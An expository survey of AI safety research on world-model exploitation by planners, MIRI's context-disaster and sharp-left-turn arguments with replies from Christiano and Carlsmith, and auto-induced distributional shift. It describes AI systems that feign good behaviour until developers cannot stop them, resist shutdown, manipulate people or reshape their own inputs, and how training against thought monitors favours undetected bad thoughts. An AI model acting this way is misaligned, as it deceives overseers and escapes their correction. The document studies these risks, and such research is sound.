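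*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real order is the reverse. The paper proves that, for large enough sets of policies, a model avoids this only if it ranks every policy correctly or rates them all the same. The proof shows that any other model misranks at least one pair of policies, but not that a planner will find that pair or will do much worse by choosing the wrong policy.

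### An agent that could win only in the copy

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, gave an early demonstration of model exploitation. They recorded 10,000 rounds of random play in a scene from the shooting game Doom, in which the player dodges fireballs that monsters shoot across a room. They trained a neural network on these recordings to predict the next screen, in compressed form, and whether the player would die. They then trained an agent entirely inside this learned copy of the game and scored it by the number of time steps it survived, up to a maximum of 2,100.

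In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters in the copy from firing at all during some rounds. In other rounds, its movements made fireballs vanish as they began to form. Neither trick works in the real game. The tricks were easier to find because the agent had access to the network's internal state as well as its predicted screens.

The network predicted a range of possible next screens, and a setting called the temperature controlled how randomly the copy picked among them. Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and tested each in 100 rounds of the real game.

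| Temperature | Average steps survived in the copy | Average steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moves at random survives about 210 steps, so the two agents with nearly perfect scores in the copy had learned nothing useful. More randomness in the copy made it harder for agents to find tricks that worked only there, but too much made the copy too difficult to learn from.

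In the first row, at a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never fired no matter what the agent did. Every policy therefore looked excellent, so this row is not really a case of an agent seeking out errors. The table also shows why the remedy needs some access to the real environment. Scores in the copy fell steadily as the temperature rose, and only tests in the real game showed that 1.15 was the best of the five settings.

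### Where a large world model goes wrong

A small network trained on random play was bound to have gaps. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) looked for gaps in a much larger model. They assembled MMBench2, a dataset of 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, walking, navigation and arcade games. Its 65,600 runs come from experts, random policies, people at a keyboard and other sources, with every action and reward recorded. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and kept the other ten for later tests.

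The model's predictions usually looked realistic even when they were wrong. Hansen and Wang call such errors hallucinations and trace them to separate stages of the prediction:

- In a *perceptual* hallucination, the model misrepresents the current scene before it predicts anything. Given an unfamiliar maze, it may place the agent and the goal correctly but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
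- In an *action-marginalized* hallucination, the predicted future hardly depends on the action. A planner can't choose well if every plan seems to lead to the same place.
- In a *scene-diverging* hallucination, something impossible happens as the prediction runs on. For example, the ball in the game Pong jumps back into play after a point.

Maps of four tasks showed that the errors were concentrated where training data were thin, especially at the edges of the region that the recorded runs had visited. Hansen and Wang therefore tested three warning signals that need no extra training. The first is how much a predicted scene changes when it is converted into an image and back. The second is how far a prediction still moves during the last stages of its computation. The third is how much predictions disagree when they are repeated from different random starting points. They divided each signal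 by the usual amount of motion in the task, because busy scenes raise all three.

On about 9,000 sequences the model had not seen, each signal's correlation with the model's prediction error had a magnitude of roughly 0.80. The researchers also checked whether the signals could identify the tasks on which the model failed. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen success, where 0.5 is chance. The signals scored 0.87 to 0.89 for ignored actions and 0.92 to 0.94 for diverging scenes. The amount of motion alone scored 0.93 for diverging scenes, so the signals added almost nothing there.

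These sequences came from recorded behaviour, and plans chosen by a planner are a much harder test. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested other warning scores on such plans. The best score based on the model's predictions reached an AUROC of only 0.56 on one task and 0.63 on another. Nearly all the failing plans had a predicted final scene as close to the training data as a real image would be. The planner had searched for a prediction that looked like reaching the goal, so the prediction looked normal whether or not the plan worked. Tian and colleagues did not test Hansen and Wang's signals, which may do better.

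### When more search helps and when it hurts

Tian and colleagues also carried out the planner's current plan after every round of its search. In each round, the planner sampled 300 sequences of actions, kept the 30 with the best predicted results and drew the next samples from near those. On Wall, a simple task in which an agent has to pass through a door into another room, the share of plans that worked fell from 56% after 11 rounds to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted results kept improving throughout the search.

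In seven of the 13 tested combinations of world model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the share was 8% or less, and in two of those it was zero.

In the Wall model's training images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model learned both rates, and its ordinary test error looked normal. The planner exploited the discrepancy by choosing actions that were too large. Further training on corrected positions raised the success rate from 39% to 82%, while limiting actions to the range in the training data raised it only to 52%. On another task, Cube, only 3% of actions were outside that range, and the limit did not help. The planner had combined ordinary actions into a novel sequence that the model mispredicted.

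But planners also fail because they search too little. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguished these failures from scoring errors on tasks with a known solution. They had the planner's own model score that solution. If it scored better than everything the planner had tried, the search was at fault, because the planner would have chosen the solution if it had found it. Otherwise, the model's scoring was at fault.

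On PushT, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, the search caused 29 of 34 failures with one world model and 23 of 28 with another. On Metaworld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, the scoring caused every failure. The known Metaworld solutions had a real cost of zero, but the first model predicted an average cost of 0.58 for them and only 0.32 for the plans the planner chose. When Jia and colleagues made the search four times larger, the number of solved tasks changed as follows.

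| Tasks | World model | Standard search | Four times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (96 tasks) | DINO-WM | 62 | 70 |
| PushT (96 tasks) | JEPA-WM | 68 | 70 |
| Metaworld (112 tasks) | DINO-WM | 45 | 43 |
| Metaworld (112 tasks) | JEPA-WM | 27 | 34 |

The last row goes against the pattern, but a gain of that size could easily be chance. The costs are more informative. On Metaworld, the larger search with DINO-WM improved the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but these improvements were almost unrelated to changes in the real cost. Similarly, *CriticJEPA* (2026) reports that when a planner improves a plan by small adjustments instead of sampling, further adjustments mainly improve the plan's score under the model.

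Jia and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the model's errors with how much the plans really differ. When the errors are comparatively small, the best-looking plan is a good one and more search helps to find it, but when they are large, more search mostly finds plans with larger errors. To test whether the model or the task was responsible, they kept PushT and its planner the same and stored DINO-WM's predictor at lower numerical precision. At 6 bits, the share of failures due to scoring rose from 22% to 80%.

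Jia and colleagues attributed 19 of 25 failures on Wall to the search, although Tian and colleagues had found model exploitation there. Both can be right, because the same search can miss a solution that the model would have scored highest and also abandon a working plan for one that the model scored too highly.

Other results limit how much exploitation of model errors can explain planners' failures. When *IMWM* (2026) replaced the learned model with the true rules of each environment, the planner barely improved, and on one task it did worse. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared how much different planners overestimated their rewards. With ten-step plans, the overestimates ranged only from 2.05 to 2.19. The paper found no evidence that its hybrid planner, which refines plans by following the model's gradients, exploited the model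 more than planners that sampled at random. The strong claim that every planner ends up in its model's worst errors is therefore false. A planner ends up there when the errors are large enough to outweigh real differences between plans and its search can reach them.

### Do fresh data, short horizons and replanning contain the problem?

Engineers have known about model exploitation for a long time. Besides penalising uncertain plans or limiting the search, they can retrain the model on what happened when the planner acted, plan only a few steps ahead, and replan often from new observations. Defenders of planning argue that these methods keep most errors small and catch the rest before they do much harm.

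Retraining applies the idea of on-policy training to the world model. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* proposes correcting the runs that the planner produces and training the model on them. Hansen and Wang tested how much the source of new data matters. They collected 50 runs per task from several sources and trained their model further on each set. The table shows a planner's scores after this training, from 0 to 1, on the ten tasks missing from the original training.

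| Source of new data | Planner's score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.28 |
| Runs with no action | 0.16 |
| Random actions | 0.23 |
| Runs chosen to trigger a warning signal | 0.33 |
| Expert | 0.36 |
| Human play | 0.36 |
| All of these | 0.39 |

Each score comes from only three attempts per task, so small differences mean little. Still, training on runs with no action made the model's predictions of held-out video far more accurate on average, but the planner's score fell because the model did not improve where the planner relied on it. The warning signal did well because it directed data collection to places where the model was likely to be wrong. Retraining can also leave or create errors elsewhere, and the planner will search the new model as thoroughly as the old one.

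Short plans give errors fewer steps in which to grow, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a horizon within which a planner can avoid serious misrankings. But short plans can fail when the target is far away. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested planners that looked five steps ahead on robot-arm tasks, and replaced the learned model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly. Success fell from 92% to 41% when the target moved from five steps away to twenty. The planner chose whatever brought it closer to the target within five steps, but some tasks require a detour first.

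The tasks took an expert between 16 and 53 steps. With the learned model and a distant goal, a planner that looked five steps ahead succeeded in 23% of attempts without feedback and 30% with replanning. Looking as far ahead as the goal raised success to 47%, so on these tasks the benefit of planning further ahead outweighed the extra prediction error. The planner did best, at 76%, when an expert supplied nearby intermediate targets. This works well for a robot arm with a library of demonstrations, but it requires an expert who can already do the task.

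Replanning has a better record. In Tian and colleagues' tests, it raised success on Cube from 64% to 70%. On Wall, where the standard procedure also stops each search after ten rounds, success rose from 54% with the first plan to 88% with the second. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) found that planning only once lowered success in every comparison, but replanning also uses computation that could go into a wider search. On PushT, with the same total search, one large search solved 70 of 144 problems, while repeated smaller searches solved 52.

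All of these tests took place in simulations. Replanning corrects a plan only after its first actions have taken effect, so, like practice, it helps little when one of those actions does irreversible damage.

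## The view that powerful actions create conditions no safe test can reproduce

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, expect powerful systems to be capable of mistakes that no one can correct. They argue that an AI able to transform the world will act in conditions unlike any in which its developers could safely test it, so its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of what it will do later. They expect its world model to remain accurate in the new conditions but its goals to fail. On the practice and planning views, by contrast, the system misjudges what its actions will do.

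### From safe tests to dangerous powers

Yudkowsky sets out part of the argument in *Context disaster*, an article on Arbital, a website of technical explanations. A *context disaster* occurs when an AI behaves well while it is weak or confined, but does harm once it is smarter or freer. He compares testing to drawing balls from a barrel. A large random sample supports firm statistical conclusions about the next ball from the same barrel, but not about balls from another one. The sample may still be informative if the barrels are similar, so the argument needs specific reasons to expect them to differ.

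MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), also by Yudkowsky, gives more of these reasons. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the kinds of thinking people do. The argument below draws on both texts.

1. A system can transform the world only if it can solve problems far from anything it practised on, because nobody can run millions of trial attempts at such a task.
2. A system with that much power and the wrong goals could do damage that nobody can undo. Developers must therefore train and test it while it is too weak or too confined to do such damage.
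3. More intelligence and power open up new actions and new ways of thinking, so the dangerous conditions differ greatly from the safe ones.
4. The system's knowledge and planning ability will carry over to the new conditions, because false beliefs lead to failed predictions, and training and experience correct those.
5. Its goals may not carry over. Many different goals lead to the same good behaviour in tests, and no failed prediction shows which of them the system has.
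6. A system that has other goals and understands its developers would behave well until they could no longer stop it, so tests of its behaviour would not expose it.
7. The first serious failure may be final, so the goals have to be right at the first critical attempt.

Yudkowsky argues that if developers built only weak systems to avoid the danger, someone else would build a strong one, and that preventing this would take a single large act by a powerful AI. The MIRI essay mentions destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, to illustrate how much power this would require, but does not propose it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagrees that a single decisive act is needed. He thinks well-behaved systems could reduce the danger gradually, for example by advancing safety research and demonstrating the risk convincingly.

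Cold Takes' *AI safety seems hard to measure* uses two comparisons to explain the gap between testing AI and using it. Testing AI that can't yet deceive or manipulate people is like studying human medicine only on lab mice, and preparing for AI far beyond human abilities is like planning for first contact with aliens. Testing more capable systems reduces the first problem but helps less with the second, because nobody has ever dealt with anything far more capable than people.

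### The same goal with more options

The argument applies even to a system that hides nothing. In the Arbital article's deliberately simple example, programmers train an AI to make people smile. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by doing its tasks well. Then it discovers tickling, and the programmers train it not to do that. As it becomes smarter, it finds that heroin would work better, and eventually that it could turn galaxies into molecular smiley faces. Apart from the patch against tickling, its goal stays the same, but the best way to achieve it changes.

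The article also states this more formally. Let V measure what people truly value, with 0 assigned to the outcome if the AI is never run, and let U measure what the AI pursues. The AI first chooses from a small set of plans, Π₁, and later from a larger set, Π₂, each time carrying out the plan it expects to score highest on U. The table shows how the programmers and the AI would rate these plans on V.

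| | Programmers' estimate for the early plan | AI's estimate for the early plan | AI's estimate for the later plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| More options | Above 0 | Above 0 | Below 0 |
| Treacherous turn | Above 0 | Below 0 | Below 0 |

In a *treacherous turn*, a term from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the AI already knows that its plan will end badly for people. It behaves well in the meantime because the programmers would otherwise change its goal, so the smile-maker might refuse for years to give anyone heroin.

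The last column contains the AI's own estimates. In both rows, it predicts a result that people would hate and goes ahead because the result scores well on U. The definition doesn't require the AI's world model to be wrong. The planner that failed on the Wall task missed its own target, whereas the smile-maker gets as many smiles as it predicted. The optimizer's curse applies to both U and the world model, but only an error in the world model leads to an outcome the system didn't predict.

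Arbital has a third category, "revving into the red", for systems in which thinking harder makes some component behave strangely. For example, an AI might behave sensibly until it is clever enough to consider extremely unlikely hypotheses with enormous stakes, which then dominate its decisions. Here too, the article describes faults that more accurate answers to factual questions would not fix.

### What a con man's good behaviour is worth

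The philosopher John Danaher objected that if an AI might always be pretending, no empirical evidence could rule out a treacherous turn. Yudkowsky replies in the same article with the example of a stranger who is due to hand over a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a transaction that would let a con man steal ten billion. Asking the stranger for five-dollar bills on Tuesday would not show whether he is honest, because an honest person and a con man would both hand them over, and evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first.

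The reply depends on how good the con man is. Suppose one stranger in ten is a con man, every stranger takes 100 tests, and honest strangers always pass. If the tests never expose a con man, the chance that a stranger who passed them all is a con man is still 10%. If each test has a 2% chance of exposing a con man, only 13% of con men pass all 100 (0.98 to the power of 100), and the chance falls to 0.1 × 0.13 / (0.1 × 0.13 + 0.9), or about 1.5%. In a comment on Christiano's essay, the researcher Sam Marks makes the corresponding point that AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are any good at it, which would give developers some chances to catch them and learn.

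Yudkowsky can answer that the 2% figure comes from weak systems and may be near zero for a strong one. The figure is hard to measure because testers can count only the deceptions that fail. The con man argument therefore shows that behavioural tests become less useful, at an unknown rate, as systems get better at deception, but not that they are useless at every level of ability.

Yudkowsky does not rule out other kinds of evidence either. The Arbital article suggests monitoring an AI's thoughts and keeping a permanent record of them, to catch its first intention to hide something before it can hide that intention. *AGI Ruin* warns that if training penalises the bad thoughts such a monitor detects, it favours bad thoughts that the monitor misses as well as better thoughts.

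### Why beliefs might survive the change and goals might not

Yudkowsky says that reality "hits back" at a wrong belief. A system that believes a bridge will hold finds out it was wrong when the bridge falls. If the fault is in how the system forms beliefs, its predictions keep failing and training keeps adjusting it. The correct answer to a question about the environment is also more or less the same for every system, whatever it wants. Goals aren't constrained in this way. The smile-maker's goal and the intended goal score the same on every test in which making people happy is the only way to get smiles, so training on those tests doesn't correct the difference.

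In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts that at some point an AI's abilities will start to work far outside its training, in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but its alignment, meaning its pursuit of the goals people intend, will fail to carry over. He calls this the *sharp left turn*. It could happen without the AI rewriting its own code, just as humans became far more capable than other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

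Soares illustrates the prediction with an imaginary company, OpenMind, which trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems follow instructions in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, and answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system suddenly becomes much more capable. It still applies what it learned about not fooling itself, because accurate beliefs help with almost any task, but its training to accept shutdown fails because being shut down interferes with almost any goal.

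Soares describes general ability as a well into which many kinds of training pull a system. That ability can serve many different goals, and no comparable force pulls the system's goal toward what the developers want. The main evidence for this is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and people evolved appetites for food and sex as a result. When they became clever enough to understand evolution, they invented condoms rather than trying to leave as many descendants as possible. Their abilities, however, still worked in new conditions, and they were able to travel to the Moon.

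Yudkowsky and Soares made a related argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith summarises it in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, training gives an AI a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce highly rated behaviour, and these drives lead to catastrophe in a more powerful system or in unfamiliar conditions. Carlsmith thinks the concern has merit but worries less about it than they do, especially for systems of intermediate ability, which matter most to him because they could do much of the safety research needed for stronger ones.

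Christiano accepts much of the asymmetry, agreeing that an AI is more likely to learn a good model of its environment and the effects of its actions than to learn a habit such as being nice. If it learns from examples of niceness, it may eventually model the physical process that produced the examples, including people's mistakes. But Christiano finds evolution a weak analogy because nobody was steering it, and thinks animal breeding is closer to what developers do. If people had been bred for friendliness, Christiano expects they would probably be friendly across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly ones had carefully continued the process, it might have broken down only far beyond present human abilities.

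### When reality does not correct beliefs

A system can correct only the errors that show up in predictions it makes and can check. The transformers trained on Manhattan taxi routes predicted legal turns almost perfectly, so training did little to improve their internal map of the streets, and the map's errors appeared only after a detour. Similarly, a system that can check thousands of results a day in chemistry and programming may know those fields very well without knowing how a country would respond to losing most of its jobs in a year, which it has never seen happen.

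Delay weakens the correction further. Christiano notes in a footnote that many bad actions have no consequences people can recognise for many years, and by then the world may be too complicated for them to judge. He raises this as a problem for human supervisors, but delay affects the AI as well. If a policy takes ten years to go wrong, a system that adopts it will see no failed prediction during that time and may act on the same belief many times.

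When an error is irreversible, an AI can benefit by learning from it while everyone else is left with the damage. A system that wrongly expects an ecosystem to recover will learn that it was wrong when the ecosystem collapses. Its beliefs improve, as Yudkowsky says, but the ecosystem is still gone. The claim that reality corrects beliefs describes what happens in the long run to a learner that survives its mistakes, and it doesn't guarantee that the damage from those mistakes can be repaired.

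The asymmetry is hardest to defend for a task that allows only one attempt. *AGI Ruin* says that an AI would not get a thousand failed tries at destroying the world's GPUs, since people would notice. Yudkowsky uses this to argue that alignment has to carry over without practice. But the AI would also have had no practice at predicting the results of such an act. If people can't expect to get alignment right the first time, it is unclear why an AI should be expected to succeed at a world-changing plan on its first attempt.

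Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that general reasoning lets an AI handle conditions it was not trained on. Soares notes that humanity reached the Moon without many generations of selection for rocket engineering. Carlsmith also cites the Moon landing, as an example of people getting something complicated right on the first try, which Carlsmith says they did by first working in lower-stakes situations that were similar enough to the real one. The landing supports both points, but it also limits Soares's. General reasoning worked in the new conditions because engineers could test the parts beforehand. An AI could also test the parts of many plans, but it is harder to see how it could rehearse a whole society's reaction.

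The asymmetry between beliefs and goals is most convincing for facts that a system can check easily and often. A system's beliefs about the long-term effects of one enormous change may go uncorrected, just like its goals. It could then do great harm by miscalculating, even if its goals were exactly what its developers intended. Yudkowsky and Soares's view gives little reason to expect this kind of failure, because the systems they consider most dangerous predict well.

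People can partly correct a system's goals as long as they supervise it and can retrain it. Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* presents the case that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities and tries to reconcile it with Soares's opposite view. Byrnes suggests that the two sides partly assume different amounts of supervision. A closely supervised system keeps getting feedback about what people want, while an autonomous one gets feedback mainly about what works. Byrnes ends up mostly pessimistic. The MIRI essay adds that human supervision is a much less reliable source of feedback than reality because raters make systematic errors, which a system can learn along with their preferences. A powerful system could also earn good ratings by deceiving or replacing the raters.

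### Is there really only one attempt?

Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) defines the first critical attempt more exactly, tying it to the first point, if there is one, at which AI systems gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. In one version, a single AI agent has this ability on its own. Before that point, developers still learn from failures that fall short of catastrophe and might even catch an AI in a failed attempt to take over.

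Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but accuses him of switching between that claim and the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano thinks the second claim is wrong because researchers already have toy models of alignment failures, standards for understanding a network's internal workings that they can't yet meet, and theoretical questions they can't yet answer. *AGI Ruin* does say that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand from less powerful systems", but it claims that this information will be about the wrong conditions.

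The disagreement is therefore mostly about how different the conditions are. *AGI Ruin* describes the move to high intelligence as a drastic distribution shift and predicts that fast capability gains will break many safeguards at about the same time. Christiano replies that no foreseeable way of building AI requires such a leap, and that developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases, so at each stage its goals only have to carry over to slightly harder conditions. He also expects training to weed out systems that hide their abilities, because developers reward impressive results. In his view, people will have seen other AIs do something slightly less impressive before any AI can build molecular machines.

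Large projects need not involve a leap either. Christiano expects early transformative systems to train on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine these skills in big collaborative projects, at first with many people involved. This answers the claim that nobody can practise a world-changing task, but a project might still fail as a whole even when each of its parts works. Christiano elsewhere describes a cascading failure of this kind among automated systems.

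Small steps help only if failures at one step are survivable and resemble those at the next. Abilities can grow smoothly but still open up new options suddenly. A system that is 1% short of being able to overpower its developers has no reason to try, but a slightly stronger one may. According to the MIRI essay, this kind of problem might first appear only in fully dangerous conditions. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* also expects gradual, predictable improvement to lead to a system capable of autonomous research, followed by a jump.

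Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about how many alignment problems will stay hidden until late. One problem is that an AI may change its outward behaviour to fool its developers. *AGI Ruin* argues that if this appears about as early as the average problem, around half of all alignment problems will appear only after it, when developers can no longer trust what they see. Christiano answers that researchers can study deception in advance. He argues that if they fail to solve it, the later problems won't matter, because deception alone is fatal, and if they solve it, they can study the later problems with systems that don't deceive them.

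*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) responds to the argument about untestable conditions by treating it as a problem of generalizing from safe options to dangerous ones. Developers can't safely test whether an AI would decline a real chance to take over the world, because they couldn't correct it if it accepted. They can watch what it does with options that would do limited harm, and study how behaviour learned with some of these carries over to others. The Moon landing relied on the same method, and it is a better bet than hoping that good behaviour in tests will simply continue. It works only if the AI isn't faking its behaviour with the safe options, and if no difference between the safe and dangerous options matters to the AI, including the obvious one that the dangerous options would succeed.

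Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) relies even less on getting things right the first time. It compares developers to a child bowling for the first time, who will probably miss the pins without bumpers along the gutters but will almost certainly hit some with them. The essay argues that even if developers can't solve alignment, they can work out how to catch and fix a misaligned model. This plan is reasonable as long as a misaligned model can still be caught, but Yudkowsky expects that condition to fail at the critical moment.

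### Human overseers outside their own experience

All these replies depend on people who can recognise a bad outcome. *AGI Ruin* notes in passing that programmers and operators used to safe systems are also outside their training distribution when they start working with dangerous ones, so their methods may break down. The independent researcher Wei Dai goes much further, arguing that human values, like machine learning systems, probably give sensible answers in a small range of familiar situations and poor ones outside it. An AI could push people out of that range without meaning any harm.

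A powerful AI system might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up. It might invent pleasures far more addictive than today's video games and social media. If people asked it to help them work out what they most want, it could end up searching for whatever their judgement overrates, much as a planner can end up searching for the errors in a faulty world model. Even while sincerely trying to help, it could produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

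Dai gives the example of a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient. May the player switch it off? Does it matter if the player saves the game first but never intends to resume it, or if an identical copy is running elsewhere? Most people have no reliable intuition about these questions because they have never faced anything similar. Always leaving the game on isn't safe either, since it could waste resources that would do more good if used differently.

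This argument applies even if developers solve the problem that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. An AI that did what people approved of would still go wrong if people approved of the wrong things in the world it had made. Dai adds that some AIs may try to change people's values on purpose. An AI can readily learn to manipulate people because it is easy to measure whether a person now agrees. Defence against manipulation is harder to teach because someone first has to distinguish manipulation from useful information.

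One reply is that people can notice when a situation is strange and reason about it rather than rely on quick intuitions. Human reasoning has already worked far outside the conditions in which it evolved. Intuitions can also check reasoning, for instance when a grand theory of society recommends mass murder. Dai accepts this but points out that both can be wrong at once, as in motivated reasoning. These checks stop many human con artists but may not stop an AI that tries far more arguments and keeps the ones that work.

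Another reply is to have AI help people clarify their values before it makes drastic changes, or to leave the problem to wiser people in the future who have better tools. Either approach is sensible if the changes can wait. Dai has also suggested giving ultimate control to idealised people, such as simulated humans living in a safe and familiar environment, so that they never face the disorienting conditions. Critics have wondered whether such sheltered people would make good judgements about a world they have not experienced, although they could choose to experience parts of it when they felt ready.

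### What each side would count as evidence

Soares says in advance that a language model answering moral questions as well as other questions would be little evidence either way, because Soares expects systems to improve on such measures before the sharp left turn. A better technical understanding of intelligence could undermine the prediction that this turn will happen. Seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn could also undermine it, but Soares can't specify these thresholds beforehand and only hopes to recognise them. A full superintelligence that stayed aligned would be convincing but would come too late to be useful. Soares admits that on this model, people who are sceptical now are likely to remain so until it is too late, and calls this inconvenient.

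If a prediction is compatible with so many favourable results, its holders should be less confident in it than they are, unless the arguments for it are very strong. Christiano similarly complains that Yudkowsky's predictions are hard to score because they apply only at some later stage. He offers to make competing predictions on any question that Yudkowsky thinks would favour Yudkowsky's way of reasoning. Christiano expects AI to do slightly less impressive things before it does very impressive ones, and he expects alignment failures to appear in weaker systems first. A sudden leap in general ability, or a serious failure with no milder version in earlier systems, would count against his view.

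Experiments could inform this dispute by testing the same safeguard across several generations of AI. Researchers would train a weaker model not to exploit some harmful option, continue the training as the model became more capable, and test whether it still held back when the option became more valuable or easier to use undetected. If the training repeatedly failed, Christiano's hope of continuous training would be much less plausible. If it worked every time, Yudkowsky would still expect it to fail once the AI could win against humans, so the result would persuade Christiano's side more than his.

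Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, and that nothing will therefore force anyone to solve it until it is too late.

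## The view that automated systems push one another into unfamiliar conditions

Automated systems that work well alone can still fail together. Each system's output becomes part of the conditions the others operate in, so it can make their training data out of date. On this view, testing systems one at a time misses the failure because it comes from how they react to each other. The simplest case is a single learner whose outputs become its later inputs.

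### How a learner can profit from changing its own inputs

Krueger and colleagues worry that an algorithm can raise its score by changing the data it encounters, which they call "auto-induced distributional shift". Suppose developers grade a news recommender on how accurately it predicts clicks. Its score can rise because it learns what its readers like, but also because their tastes narrow or the unpredictable readers leave. Developers can't tell from the score alone which of these happened.

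The researchers call an incentive *hidden* if a learner would not learn to act on it. They built two small tests to find out which training methods keep the incentive to cause shift hidden.

In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the learner guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 (0.5²) to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's whole variance from the error a step later. This lowers the total error if that variance is more than 0.25. A learner passes the test if it keeps guessing zero.

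The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 in the next round, so constant cooperation averages 0 per round and constant defection −0.5. The researchers set the agent to maximize only its immediate reward. It passes if it defects, because an agent that ignores the future has no reason to manipulate its future inputs.

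Ordinary training methods passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added meta-learning, in which an outer program adjusts how the learners learn. They used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed the tests, even though the loss and reward were the same. The outer program compares learners after their earlier choices have taken effect, so it tends to copy those that have made their own conditions easier.

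Failures occurred even when the outer program intervened after every move. The researchers suggest this happens because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so it is receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation when the program compares scores. Q-learning, a standard method without meta-learning, can fail in a similar way. It cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

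Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Seeing an article made a user more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. The training method caused extra change only when the recommender was more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker recommenders could not benefit from changing their users. The researchers built these changes into the simulation, so the result shows how a training method can increase them but not how easily real readers change.

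One proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from any change it makes. This mostly worked in two small tests but not in a news simulation. Deployed systems that share users or roads similarly have to work in conditions that other systems helped create. Sharing may weaken a system's incentive to change those conditions, but it does not stop them from changing.

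### Forecasts that move what they forecast

Developers usually respond to distribution shift by retraining. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out when retraining succeeds if the model itself causes the shift. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

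Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises when the model is in use. Each round of retraining chooses the settings that would have done best on the cases the previous model produced. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the cases it produces gives back the same model.

Suppose the model is a single forecast θ, and the outcome it leads to is a + bθ. The best forecast for the last round's data is the last round's outcome, so

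θ(t+1) = a + bθ(t).

The forecast stops changing when θ = a + bθ, which gives θ* = a/(1 − b). Subtracting this from both sides of the rule gives

θ(t+1) − θ* = b × (θ(t) − θ*).

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable forecast by b. The distance shrinks if b is between −1 and 1, and grows if b is above 1 or below −1. The table shows two cases with a = 10 and a first forecast of 5.

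| Rounds of retraining | b = 0.5 | b = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 16.3 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 19.5 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 22.0 |

The middle column could describe the bank. Suppose 10% of borrowers would default if the bank expected no defaults, and each percentage point of forecast risk raises the default rate by half a point because the bank charges more interest. With repeated retraining, the forecast settles at 20%. It is then accurate, so an accuracy test would not reveal that half of the defaults happen only because the forecast led to higher interest.

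The last column could represent a traffic forecast, in minutes of delay, that sends drivers to other roads. Each extra minute in the forecast reduces the real delay by 1.2 minutes. The stable forecast is about 4.5 minutes, and the first forecast is only half a minute away, but each round of retraining overshoots by more than the last. Real delays can't fall below zero, so the swings would eventually stop growing, but the forecast might never settle. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

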